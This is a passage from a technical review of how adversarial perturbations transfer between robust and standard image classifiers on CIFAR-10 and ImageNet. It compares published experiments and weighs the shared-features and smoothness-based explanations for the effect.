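Earlier, smaller experiments had suggested that robust sources are the best choice against robust targets. *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) compared five CIFAR-10 WideResNets as sources for 20-step PGD: one standard, two trained on one-step perturbations, one trained on PGD, and one trained to resist universal perturbations. Perturbations from the last network transferred best and lowered the accuracy of both standard and robust targets. *STBA* (2024) tested transfer among eight networks, half of them adversarially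 trained, and also found that perturbations from the robust networks transferred better.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) reports the largest comparison, with nine attacks tested on 181 models. The robust models came from RobustBench. The CIFAR-10 tests used four standard and three robust sources against 12 standard and 66 robust targets. The ImageNet tests used eight standard and three robust sources against 68 standard and 17 robust targets. No source was also a target, so none of the results come from a white-box attack. The perturbation budgets were 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, the same as in RobustBench's rankings.

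Running every robust model as a source would have taken too much computation, so Fenaux and colleagues ranked the models by accuracy under AutoAttack and used the worst, median and best on each dataset as sources. The table gives the error added on robust targets, in percentage points, averaged over the nine attacks. Without an attack, these targets misclassified 12.28% of CIFAR-10 images and 28.34% of ImageNet images.

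| Source | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.54 | 1.70 |
| Least robust | 7.15 | 3.41 |
| Median | 9.00 | 4.22 |
| Most robust | 8.27 | 4.38 |

On CIFAR-10, attacks from robust source models did on average about three times as much damage as attacks from standard ones, and on ImageNet they did more than twice as much. These averages include some very weak attacks. VNI-FGSM, a strong iterative attack, added 3.40 points on CIFAR-10 from standard sources and 17.19 from the median robust source. Two of the weakest attacks, BIA and SSAH, did no better with robust sources on ImageNet.

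Fenaux and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations badly underestimated transfer attacks on robust models because they used only standard sources. On CIFAR-10, the best of the nine attacks added 4.61 points with standard sources, compared with 17.19 for the best attack with a robust source. A robust model can therefore appear almost immune to transfer attacks if the tester uses only standard sources.

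The study does not state how its robust source models were trained. Several of the top CIFAR-10 models in RobustBench were trained with the TRADES loss, so the most robust source may well have been too. But the study does not compare training methods, so its averages cannot isolate any effect of TRADES.

The table also suggests that, among robust sources, the degree of robustness matters little. To test this further, Fenaux and colleagues divided 68 robust CIFAR-10 models into ten groups by accuracy under AutoAttack, then used one randomly chosen model from each group to attack the other robust models. For each of the nine attacks, the correlation between the source's robustness and the strength of transfer was between −0.5 and 0.5, and they concluded that robustness was not a significant factor.

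Springer and colleagues, by contrast, found that transfer to robust targets improved steadily as the source became more robust. The two findings are compatible. They varied only the training budget of a single architecture, starting from a network with no robustness. The ten RobustBench models also differed in architecture and training data, either of which could hide a moderate effect. With only ten sources, even a correlation of 0.5 is hard to distinguish from chance.

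*RobustBlack* (2024) criticises a previous study of source and target robustness for using a plain adversarially trained ResNet-50 as its robust source, which later tests showed to be only slightly robust. Fenaux and colleagues' wide range of sources answers this criticism because it includes some of the strongest defences available, and perturbations from these also transferred to robust targets better than those from standard sources.

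Their paper's main question was whether a company should reveal that its classifier is defended. They treated this as a game in which the attacker picks a standard or robust source model and the defender picks a standard or robust classifier. An attacker who knows the defender's choice can match it. Revealing the defender's choice helped the attacker in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, but the defender lost only 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points of accuracy.

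In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found a much larger effect on ImageNet. They used Free adversarial training, a version of Mądry and colleagues' method that takes less compute because it uses each backward pass to update both the perturbation and the weights. It repeats every batch, here four times, with training perturbations limited to 2/255.

The transfer experiment used standard and robust versions of four source architectures (DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny) and eight larger target architectures. The attack was Momentum Integrated Gradient (MIG), which averages gradients over 20 copies of the image, from nearly black to full brightness, and carries momentum from one step to the next. The perturbation budget was 16/255, and the test set contained 2,000 images, two from each class.

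Robust target models kept an average accuracy of 48.09% against perturbations made on standard models and 13.16% against those made on robust models. The difference held for every pair of architectures. The robust targets' lowest accuracy against any standard source was 38.85%, which is higher than their best accuracy against any robust source, 27.80%.

However, these targets had little protection against an attack of this size. The perturbations were eight times as large as those used in training, and white-box PGD at only 5/255 reduced the robust DenseNet-201 to 9.71% accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that large perturbations generated on robust source models defeat slightly robust networks. It does not show that such networks fail against transfer attacks no larger than the perturbations used in their training.

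### Transfer to standard targets

Against standard targets, Fenaux and colleagues found the opposite ranking. Their standard targets misclassified 5.98% of CIFAR-10 images and 24.22% of ImageNet images without an attack. The attacks added the following errors, again in percentage points and averaged over nine attacks:

| Source | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.43 | 33.21 |
| Least robust | 14.72 | 5.36 |
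| Median | 20.85 | 8.16 |
| Most robust | 22.23 | 7.75 |

On both datasets, perturbations made on standard models did at least three times as much damage as those made on any robust model. An attacker who expects a standard target would therefore lose most of the attack's strength by using one of these robust models as the source instead.

The LGV attack is an exception to the size of this gap. On CIFAR-10 it added 92.45 points from standard sources, 89.50 from the most robust source and 85.91 from the median one, but only 46.02 from the least robust. Before computing the perturbation, LGV trains the source further at a high learning rate, without adversarial training. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that this may make the robust source less robust. If so, LGV's results are weak evidence about transfer from robust models, because LGV no longer computes the perturbation on the robust model that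 the experimenters selected.

LGV also makes robust sources look better in the averages. Without it, the mean added error on CIFAR-10 would be 68.8 points from standard sources and between 10.8 and 13.8 from robust ones. SSAH was the only attack on CIFAR-10 that did better with all three robust sources than with standard ones, but it never added more than 9.7 points to the error of standard targets.

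Awad and colleagues found that perturbations made with robust sources also transferred better to standard targets. The targets averaged 26.58% accuracy on perturbations from robust sources and 32.88% on those from standard sources. This 6.3-point advantage is much smaller than the 35-point advantage against robust targets, but it is fairly consistent. The robust version of a source lowered accuracy more than the standard version in 27 of 32 pairings of source architecture and target.

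Three of the five exceptions are transfers within a family: DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-201, EfficientNet-B0 to EfficientNet-B7, and ViT-Tiny to ViT-Base. Awad and colleagues suggest that closely related networks learn such similar features that perturbations from a standard source already transfer well. An attacker who knows the target's architecture may therefore gain less from a robust source.

The choice of source architecture mattered at least as much as the training. Averaging the published results over the eight standard targets gives these accuracies:

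| Source architecture | Standard version | Robust version |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 22.8% | 19.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 28.5% | 23.6% |
| MobileNetV2 | 40.0% | 28.2% |
| ViT-Tiny | 40.2% | 34.9% |

Every architecture became a stronger source of transferred perturbations after adversarial training. But perturbations from the standard EfficientNet-B0 were more effective than those from the robust versions of the other three architectures, so comparing a standard source with a robust source of a different architecture could favour either one.

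### Why the two studies could disagree

Both studies tested standard ImageNet networks, so the difference between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet cannot explain the conflict. Nor can the choice of measure, because both counted the target's mistakes on all images. The table converts Fenaux and colleagues' ImageNet results to target accuracy, so that the two sets of figures use the same scale:

| | Fenaux and colleagues | Awad and colleagues |
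|---|---|---|
| Robust sources | Three RobustBench models | Four networks trained at 2/255 |
| Standard sources | Eight models, chosen separately | The same four architectures |
| Attack | Mean of nine | MIG |
| Attack budget | 4/255 | 16/255 |
| Standard targets | 68 | 8 |
| Accuracy, standard source | 42.57% | 32.88% |
| Accuracy, robust source | 67.62% to 70.42% | 26.58% |

The most likely explanation is the size of the attack relative to the source's robustness. Awad and colleagues used perturbations eight times their sources' training budget, against which the sources had almost no robustness. Even at 4/255, white-box PGD reduced the accuracy of all four robust sources to below 14%. Fenaux and colleagues used the attack budget at which RobustBench ranks its models, and the strongest ImageNet models there still classify more than half of all images correctly under direct attack. A search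 on such a source often finds no perturbation that fools even the source.

Springer and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They also used a budget of 16/255 on ImageNet, and slightly robust sources again did better against standard targets. As the source became more robust, this advantage shrank and eventually reversed for some targets, although the attack budget stayed the same. The two studies' training budgets are hard to compare because Springer and colleagues measured theirs in the l2 norm and Awad and colleagues in the l-infinity norm, so it is uncertain whether Awad and colleagues' sources would count as slightly robust on Springer's scale.

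In Fenaux and colleagues' own figures, the least robust source on each dataset transferred worst to standard targets, which complicates the idea that less robustness improves transfer. This is only one model per dataset, and it differs from the others in more than robustness. Still, the result suggests that a weak defence is not enough to make a good source when the attack budget is small.

The other design differences seem less likely to explain a reversal this large. Unmatched architectures could matter, since Awad and colleagues' standard sources differed by as much as 17 points. But Fenaux and colleagues, averaging over several standard sources, found a gap of at least 25 points on ImageNet and 49 on CIFAR-10. The choice of attack could matter too, as LGV shows. MIG was not among the nine attacks, but all nine transferred better from standard sources to standard ImageNet targets, so MIG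 would have to be unusual to explain the reversal.

A simple experiment could separate these explanations by attacking the same standard targets from Awad and colleagues' eight sources at both 4/255 and 16/255. If the robust sources lost their advantage at 4/255, the attack's size would be the main cause. If they kept it, the cause would more likely be MIG or how the two groups of robust sources were trained.

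Fenaux and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment is more relevant to how a TRADES network trained at 8/255 would perform as a source at the same budget. It suggests that the network would be a better source than a standard one against robust targets, but a much worse one against standard targets. The original TRADES experiment supports the first prediction but could not test the second because it had no standard target.

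## Why perturbations made on robust models transfer

Perturbations made on a robust model fool robust targets more effectively than those made on a standard model, but against standard targets the ranking varies between experiments. Researchers have offered two main explanations. One is that robust networks rely on image patterns that other classifiers also use. The other concerns the shape of the source model's loss, particularly how far an attacker can follow its gradient before the gradient changes direction.

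### The shared-features argument

The vocabulary comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. A feature, in their sense, is any function that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. They consider two classes with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and scale every feature $f$ to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst permitted perturbation:

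$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Suppose a feature equals +1 or −1 on every unperturbed image and has the same sign as the label on 90% of them. Its average agreement with the label is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If a permitted perturbation can shift the feature by at most 0.3, the average under attack is still 0.5, so the feature is robust, or stable. If a perturbation can shift it by 1.5, the average can fall to −0.7. The feature is then useful but non-robust, or fragile, because an attacker can make it point to the wrong class.

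The argument for transfer from robust models then has four premises:

1. Standard classifiers use both stable and fragile patterns, because ordinary training rewards anything that predicts the label.
2. Robust training removes most of the reliance on fragile patterns.
3. A perturbation that fools a robust model therefore has to alter stable patterns.
4. Other classifiers use the same stable patterns, so the perturbation misleads them too.

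Ilyas and colleagues argued for the first two, and attributed transfer between standard models to the fragile patterns those models share. Awad and colleagues extended this reasoning to perturbations made on robust models.

### Evidence that classifiers use fragile patterns

In their best-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They perturbed each image slightly until a standard network assigned it a chosen wrong class, then relabelled the image with that class. An image that still looks like a dog might be labelled "frog". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

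In one version, every image of a class received the same wrong label, so the stable patterns consistently predicted the wrong class. The new network still classified 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. On Restricted ImageNet it reached 64.4%. It can only have learned this from the perturbations, so they must contain patterns that also occur in real images of the labelled class.

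A second version used randomly chosen wrong labels and gave higher accuracies, 63.3% and 87.9%, but its results are harder to interpret. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) calculated that faint stable patterns in the perturbations could account for at least 23.5 of the roughly 88 percentage points. That explanation works less well for the version with consistent labels, because the network there learns to associate the original image's much stronger stable patterns with the wrong class.

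The size of the effect depends on the attack. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, repeated the consistent-label experiment on CIFAR-10 with l-infinity perturbations of 8/255. The new network classified 23.7% of ordinary test images correctly and gave 40.4% the wrong label that images of their class had in training. It had learned both stable and fragile patterns, and the stable ones more strongly. This supports the claim that classifiers use both, but not the stronger claim that fragile patterns dominate.

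### What robust training removes

Ilyas and colleagues worked out the effect of robust training for a simple problem in which each class is a Gaussian cloud of points. When the inputs vary independently, the standard classifier gives each input a weight equal to its class mean divided by its variance. Training against l2 perturbations leaves the means unchanged but, in a slightly relaxed version of the problem, replaces each variance $v$ with

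$$v_r = \frac{v}{2} + c + \sqrt{c\,v + \frac{v^2}{4}}$$

where $c$ grows with the training budget. Take one input with class means of ±1 and a variance of 1, and another with means of ±0.1 and a variance of 0.01. Each separates the classes equally well, but a shift of only 0.1 moves a typical value of the second input to the midpoint between the classes. Standard training gives the two inputs weights of 1 and 10. With $c = 1$, the variances become 2.62 and 1.11, and the weights become 0.38 and 0.09. The fragile input goes from ten times the weight of the stable one to less than a quarter of it.

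For real images, "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used a robust network to build a training set with mostly stable patterns. For each training image, an unrelated image was changed until the robust network's penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores, responded to it as it did to the training image. An ordinary network trained on the changed images had good natural accuracy and some robustness. When a standard network was used to build the set instead, the network trained on it had good accuracy but almost no robustness.

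Later tests found less robustness than this suggests. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the construction on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* and measured only 12.37% accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 4/255. Removing fragile patterns from the data is evidently not enough to make an ordinary network robust.

This does not seriously threaten the second premise, because it almost follows from the definition of robustness. If a network's output hardly moves within the perturbation budget, the network cannot give much weight to anything an attacker can reverse within that budget. The size of the budget matters, though, because Awad and colleagues used a much larger budget for attacks than for training. A pattern that survives the smaller perturbation may be easy to reverse with the larger one, so fooling a source model trained this way does not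 require changing anything that is stable at the larger budget.

### What attribution maps add

Awad and colleagues support the third premise with integrated gradients, the averaged gradients that guide their MIG attack. Multiplying each pixel's average gradient by its value gives a map of how much each pixel contributes to the network's output. For a picture of an ostrich, the map for the robust DenseNet-121 highlighted the head, body and legs, while the map for the standard version emphasised feather texture and patches of background.

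They conclude that perturbations from robust models disrupt parts of the object that many networks use. They also observe that even the standard EfficientNet-B0 has widely spread attributions, and they give this as the reason it is such a strong source.

This is weak evidence. It consists of a few illustrative images, with no measure of how semantic a map is and no test of whether such a measure predicts transfer. The maps show which pixels affect the output, but not how the perturbation changes those pixels. An attack could confine its perturbation to the ostrich's body and still change only the texture there. Multiplying by pixel value also gives a black pixel zero attribution, however much the output depends on it. Because MIG follows the same gradients, the maps are not an independent check on what the attack targets.

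### Measuring the overlap between networks

Springer and colleagues tested the fourth premise more directly by checking whether a perturbation changes the internal responses of two networks in the same way. They picked 10 target images and 990 starting images, all from different ImageNet classes. For each of the 9,900 pairs, they perturbed the starting image by up to 16/255 until the source's penultimate layer responded to it much as it did to the target image. They then gave the perturbed image and the target image to a different network and computed the cosine similarity between its two responses, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

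The sources were ResNet-50 networks with different l2 training budgets, and the networks in the rows below are all standard:

| Second network | Standard source | Trained at 0.1 | Trained at 0.5 | Trained at 1 | Trained at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.520 | 0.486 | 0.333 |
| ResNet-50 V2 | 0.284 | 0.497 | 0.510 | 0.484 | 0.321 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.672 | 0.726 | 0.706 | 0.679 | 0.584 |
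| ViT | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.206 | 0.203 | 0.086 |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.606 | 0.613 | 0.566 |

The rows are hard to compare with one another because unrelated images may already produce similar responses in some networks. Within each row, the similarity rises with a little robustness, then falls as robustness increases further. It peaks at about the same training budgets as targeted transfer does, and these budgets are larger for transformers than for convolutional networks.

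Springer and colleagues infer that standard networks share surprisingly few features, and that ordinary transfer between them depends on a small number of highly vulnerable ones. Slightly robust networks share features with every network tested. The researchers suspect that very robust networks ignore many of the fragile patterns that standard targets use, which would explain the decline in transfer.

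These results are the best evidence for shared features because they do not depend on whether a label changes. But they still measure the success of an attack, and the similarities would also rise if slightly robust networks were better sources only because their gradients are easier to follow. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

Li, Wang and colleagues found that the sharing of fragile patterns depends on the training method. They trained new networks on images that contained only the fragile patterns of a standard classifier. Ordinary supervised training still worked fairly well, but methods that learn without labels did much worse. On Tiny ImageNet, supervised training reached 64.5% of the accuracy it achieved with the original images. Contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise two altered copies of one picture as related, reached 7.4%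 of its original accuracy. With images built from stable patterns, the figures were 88.0% for supervised training and 77.5% for contrastive learning. Adversarial examples also transferred well between architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same.

Networks thus seem to share fragile patterns mainly when they are trained in the same way. This fits Springer and colleagues' finding that only perturbations made on robust models had much success against CLIP, which did not learn from class labels.

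### Adversarial examples that carry no features

Nakkiran's main objection is that a perturbation can fool a network without changing any pattern that other networks use. He attacked a standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with the help of ten other ResNet-18s trained from different random starting weights. The search looked for a perturbation that would make the first network $f$ answer with a target class $t$ while the other ten, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, kept the correct class $y$:

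$$\min_{\delta}\; L(f, x+\delta, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x+\delta, y)$$

He then tested the perturbed images on a newly trained ResNet-18 that had played no part in the search. The budget was 8/255:

| Attack | Fools the source | Gives the new network the target class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's search | 98.6% | 0.8% |

The second attack fools its source model almost as reliably as the first, but its adversarial examples rarely fool other models. A network trained on the relabelled images from this attack classified only 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly, so it learned nothing useful about the target classes from the perturbations. Whether an adversarial example contains a real pattern therefore depends on the method used to find the example.

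Nakkiran also built a problem in which a network can become fragile even though the data have no fragile patterns. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels flipped. A simple linear rule resists perturbations of up to 0.9 on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But when a ResNet-18 was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image. The network became fragile because it memorised the wrong labels, and stopping the training after one pass through the data gave a robust network.

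He also considers the formal definition vacuous, because for every robust feature, some function agrees with it on all real images but changes abruptly when those images are altered slightly. That function counts as a useful non-robust feature, so every dataset has such features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definition does not fully capture the intuitive idea, and rely on their experiments to support their argument.

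In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples are bugs, but argue that Nakkiran's results strengthen the link between features and transfer, because the perturbations that do not transfer also contain nothing a model can learn. They had already trained five architectures on the relabelled images made with a ResNet-50, and found that the architectures that learned more from these images were also more vulnerable to perturbations made on the ResNet-50. Nakkiran's perturbations fit this trend.

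The reply seems right about why perturbations transfer, but the objection still weakens the third premise, because an attack can succeed without changing anything that other networks use. The premise is more plausible when the source network is robust, since robust training removes many easy ways of fooling the network, including some bugs. Nakkiran attacked only a standard network, so his results do not show how often a robust one can be fooled without changing the patterns it shares with other networks.

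### A linear example

A small calculation shows when a robust source should be stronger. Let each model compute a score as a weighted sum of three inputs, where the first input is a stable pattern and the other two are fragile ones. The attacker takes a step of length 1 in the l2 norm, in the direction that lowers the source's score fastest. If the source has weights $w_S$ and the target has weights $w_T$, the target's score falls by

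$$\frac{w_T \cdot w_S}{\|w_S\|_2} = \|w_T\|_2 \cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the two sets of weights. Take a standard source F = (1, 2, 0) and a robust source R = (2, 0, 0). Against F, the step is −(1, 2, 0)/√5, or about (−0.45, −0.89, 0), so most of it goes into the fragile second input. Against R, the step is (−1, 0, 0).

| Target | Weights | Fall with F as source | Fall with R as source |
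|---|---|---|---|
| G, standard | (1, 0, 2) | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| G′, standard | (1, 2, 0.5) | 2.24 | 1.00 |
| R, robust | (2, 0, 0) | 0.89 | 2.00 |

G relies on a fragile pattern that F ignores. The part of F's step that changes F's own fragile pattern has no effect on G, so a step computed on R works better against G. G′ relies on the same fragile pattern as F, so a step computed on F is more than twice as effective against G′ as one computed on R. R is also the better source against the robust target, which uses neither fragile pattern.

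The sources are the same in all three rows, so which one is stronger depends only on their overlap with the target. If the target has a weight of 1 on the stable pattern and $s$ on F's fragile one, a perturbation from F lowers the score by (1 + 2s)/√5 and one from R lowers it by 1. F is stronger when $s$ exceeds about 0.62. The shared-features argument explains why perturbations from robust models transfer, but not whether they transfer better than those from a standard model. They may not if the target shares the standard model's fragile patterns.

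Under the l2 budget, moving one input leaves less for the others. Most of the experiments use an l-infinity budget, under which every input can move by the full amount. F's sign step would then move the stable input as far as R's does, and both steps would lower G equally.

Two patterns compete again when they involve the same pixels. Suppose the stable pattern is the sum of two pixel values and the fragile pattern is the first value minus the second. A standard source model that gives these patterns weights of 1 and 2 has pixel weights of (3, −1), so the sign step lowers the first pixel and raises the second, which leaves their sum, the stable pattern, unchanged. A robust source model that uses only the sum lowers both pixels. Patterns in photographs overlap like this very often, so the l2 example probably applies to them reasonably well.

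A more serious limitation of a linear model is that its gradient is the same at every input, so doubling the step doubles every number in the table without changing which source is better. Yet the conflicting results on standard targets suggest that the ranking depends on the size of the attack. Explaining that requires models whose gradients vary with the input.

### Smoothness and gradient similarity

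Zhang, Hu and colleagues explain the strength of a source by two properties. The first is smoothness, which they define through the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes as the pixels change. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. They average this over images:

$$\sigma_F = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_{\max}\big(\nabla_x^2 L_F(x,y)\big)\big]$$

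A model with lower curvature is smoother. Suppose the gradient has length 2 at the original image and the attacker moves a distance of 0.5. If the curvature is at most 1, the gradient changes by at most 0.5, so its direction stays close to where it started. If the curvature is 10, the gradient can change by 5, enough to reverse its direction.

Gradient similarity is the cosine of the angle between the loss gradients of the source $F$ and the target $G$ at the same image:

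$$S(F,G,x) = \frac{\nabla_x L_F \cdot \nabla_x L_G}{\|\nabla_x L_F\|_2\,\|\nabla_x L_G\|_2}$$

In the linear example, this is the cosine in the formula for the fall in score. It is 0.20 between F and G and 0.98 between F and G′.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues adapt a theorem from *TRS* that gives a lower bound on the probability of transfer under the strict per-image definition. With the attack held fixed, the bound has the form

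$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \ge C - k\sqrt{1 - S}$$

where $S$ is the lowest gradient similarity over the data and $k$ is positive. Four properties of the source affect it:

- The probability that the perturbation fools the source raises the bound. A perturbation that fails on the source has no strict transfer to count.
- The source's natural error lowers the bound, as does the target's, because both models must classify the original image correctly.
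- The source's curvature lowers $C$. It enters through a correction of $\sigma\varepsilon^2/2$, where σ is here the largest curvature over the data and ε is the attack budget. Quadrupling the budget makes this correction 16 times as large, while the effect of the gradient itself grows only fourfold.
- Gradient similarity raises the bound by shrinking the term that is subtracted.

The bound guarantees very little in practice. Even in a favourable case, with $C = 1$ and $k = \sqrt{2}$, it reaches zero when the similarity falls to 0.5, and a bound below zero holds for any attack. Zhang, Hu and colleagues measured an average similarity of only 0.141 between a standard ResNet-18 and a standard VGG16 on CIFAR-10, and the theorem uses the lowest similarity, not the average. The theorem is therefore useful for identifying what might matter, but the evidence for the account comes from the measurements.

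### Why transfer rises and then falls

Adversarial training minimises the clean loss plus the largest rise in loss within the training budget. If an image lies at a local minimum of the loss, the gradient there is zero, and the rise is approximately half the curvature times the square of the budget. Adversarial training therefore penalises curvature, more strongly as the budget grows. Not every image lies at a local minimum, and where the gradient is not zero, training first reduces its length.

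Zhang, Hu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 source models on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 source models on ImageNette with a range of training budgets, repeating each setting with three random seeds. As the budget grew, curvature fell steeply at first and then levelled off, because the models were already very smooth. Gradient similarity to the standard target models declined gradually. Transfer improved at first, while smoothness increased a lot and similarity fell only a little, then worsened as similarity kept falling and smoothness increased little further.

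They also tested ways of smoothing a network without adversarial examples. Input gradient regularisation penalises the length of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels. Jacobian regularisation does the same for the slopes of the raw class scores. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) seeks weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. The table gives the success rates of untargeted PGD, averaged over four standard targets on each dataset:

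| Source training | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNette, 4/255 | ImageNette, 8/255 | ImageNette, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.2% | 81.1% | 11.3% | 27.1% | 59.1% |
| Adversarial | 57.0% | 86.9% | 16.6% | 58.1% | 97.1% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 74.2% | 94.1% | 26.5% | 69.8% | 94.8% |
| SAM | 75.9% | 97.1% | 19.5% | 52.1% | 86.2% |

On ImageNette, the advantage of the adversarially trained source grows from 5 points at the smallest attack budget to 38 at the largest, as expected if curvature matters more over longer distances. Networks trained without adversarial examples were often even better sources, so adversarial training is not necessary for perturbations to transfer well.

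Both smoothing methods also raised gradient similarity, so their results do not isolate the effect of smoothness. Input gradient regularisation offers a cleaner comparison because it left the similarity between the ResNet-18 source and the VGG16 target almost unchanged, at 0.139 instead of 0.141. Success against VGG16 still rose from 42.3% to 55.6% at 4/255, and from 71.4% to 93.2% at 8/255.

Label smoothing, which trains a network to make less confident predictions, had the opposite result. It made the source model smoother but cut similarity to about 0.05, and transfer success against VGG16 at a perturbation size of 8/255 fell from 71.4% to about 45%. Smoothness helps transfer but cannot make up for a large loss of similarity.

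Across all the sources, similarity and smoothness together accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in success rates, depending on the target and attack budget. For all four CIFAR-10 targets, success correlated less with similarity and more with smoothness as the budget grew. For DenseNet-121, the correlation with similarity fell from 0.88 at 4/255 to 0.59 at 16/255, while the correlation with smoothness rose from 0.42 to 0.70. The networks differ in several respects, so these correlations support the account but don't prove that either property causes transfer.

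### The off-manifold hypothesis

To explain why adversarial training reduces gradient similarity, Zhang, Hu and colleagues propose that it changes the data the source learns from. Real photographs occupy only a thin region, often called the data manifold, of the space of possible pixel values. Adversarial perturbations can push images out of this region, and a larger training budget lets them push images farther. A source trained on such images would learn a different distribution from a target trained on clean ones, so its gradients would point in different directions from the target's.

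To test this, they changed the training data in other ways. Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels, CutMix pastes part of one image into another, and Cutout masks a region. On CIFAR-10, similarity to the standard VGG16 target started at 0.141. Mixup and CutMix each lowered it by about 0.1, and Cutout lowered it by 0.038. Transfer generally worsened too, more so with stronger alterations.

This supports the general claim that a source trained on different data has less similar gradients. It does not show that off-manifold images cause the lower similarity in adversarial training, because label smoothing lowers similarity by nearly as much as mixup without changing the images.

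The shared-features account is a simpler explanation. In the linear example, the similarity to G′ is 0.98 for the standard source and 0.44 for the robust one. The only reason for the difference is that the robust source does not use a fragile pattern that G′ uses. This does not require any training image to leave the manifold. Both mechanisms could operate in real networks, and the measurements do not distinguish between them.

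### Which observations each account explains

The accounts are related because gradient similarity partly measures feature overlap. The second account also includes curvature, which makes the size of the attack matter.

| Observation | Shared features | Smoothness and gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Robust sources do better against robust targets | Follows, because both use stable patterns | Fits if robust models have similar gradients |
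| Standard sources do better against standard targets in some tests at small attack budgets | Fits if the models share fragile patterns | Fits, because curvature matters little over short distances |
| Robust sources can do better against standard targets at large attack budgets | No clear reason for the ranking to change with the budget | Follows if the gain in smoothness outweighs the loss of similarity |
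| Transfer rises and then falls as the training budget grows | Follows if standard sources rely too heavily on fragile patterns | Follows from the two measured trends |
| The best training budget is larger for transformer targets | Fits if transformers share fewer of the source's fragile patterns | Fits only if similarity declines more slowly for transformers |
| Robust sources have no advantage on MNIST | Unexplained | Unexplained |

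Some direct evidence supports the first row. On CIFAR-10, a slightly robust source had a gradient similarity of 0.178 to a slightly robust target, compared with 0.131 for a standard source. When the target was a VGG16 with a training budget of 0.05, perturbations made on a ResNet-18 trained in the same way succeeded on 69.6% of images, compared with 22.5% for those made on a standard ResNet-18.

Transfer can rise and then fall even without curvature. Suppose the source has a weight of 1 on a stable pattern and $s$ on a fragile one, and robust training reduces $s$ from 2 to 0. For a target with weights (1, 1), the drop in the target's score grows from 1.34 to a peak of 1.41 at $s = 1$, then shrinks to 1.00. For a target that uses less of the fragile pattern, with weights (1, 0.5), the drop starts at 0.89, peaks at 1.12 when $s = 0.5$, and ends at 1.00.

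The second target's peak comes after more of the fragile pattern has been removed, and even the fully robust source beats the standard one. Springer and colleagues' overlap measurements have a similar shape. The source trained at 5 has less overlap than the standard source for DenseNet-121, but more for all four transformer-based networks.

Curvature is more useful for explaining why Awad and colleagues and Fenaux and colleagues found opposite rankings against standard targets at different attack budgets. Fenaux and colleagues also found that the degree of robustness hardly matters among robust sources. This fits the levelling-off of smoothness, but it would also be expected if most robust networks had already stopped relying on the same fragile patterns.

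### What TRADES itself might contribute

Both accounts apply to robust training in general. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* describes the TRADES penalty as a way to push the decision boundary away from the data by making the output change less around each image. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues found that TRADES can produce networks that are flatter in this sense than those produced by Mądry training. This does not establish that the networks are smoother in the Hessian sense, which depends on curvature, because a steep straight slope has no curvature.

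There is still a reason to expect TRADES networks to be good sources. When a perturbation changes each class probability $p_i$ by a small amount $\Delta p_i$, the KL divergence is approximately

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{(\Delta p_i)^2}{p_i}$$

The TRADES penalty grows with the square of the change in output. At small perturbation budgets, it acts much like a penalty on the output's slopes, which resembles the Jacobian regularisation that worked well in Zhang, Hu and colleagues' tests. TRADES also applies its label loss only to clean images. If off-manifold training images cause the drop in gradient similarity, TRADES might reduce it less than Mądry training does.

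These are conjectures. None of the transfer experiments described so far tests them, because none compares TRADES and Mądry sources on the same target.

To isolate the effect of the penalty, researchers could train TRADES and Mądry source models with the same architecture, data and training budget, then compare pairs with equal accuracy under AutoAttack. If their accuracy differed, a difference in transfer might only reflect a difference in robustness. The researchers would use each source to attack the same standard and robust targets at several attack budgets, and measure the source's curvature and gradient similarity. They could train a third source with the TRADES loss but use the correct label to search for perturbations, as Li, Liang and colleagues did in their work on instability. If perturbations from this source transferred as well as those from ordinary TRADES, the label-free search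 would not be responsible for the effect.

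## Whether people still see the same image

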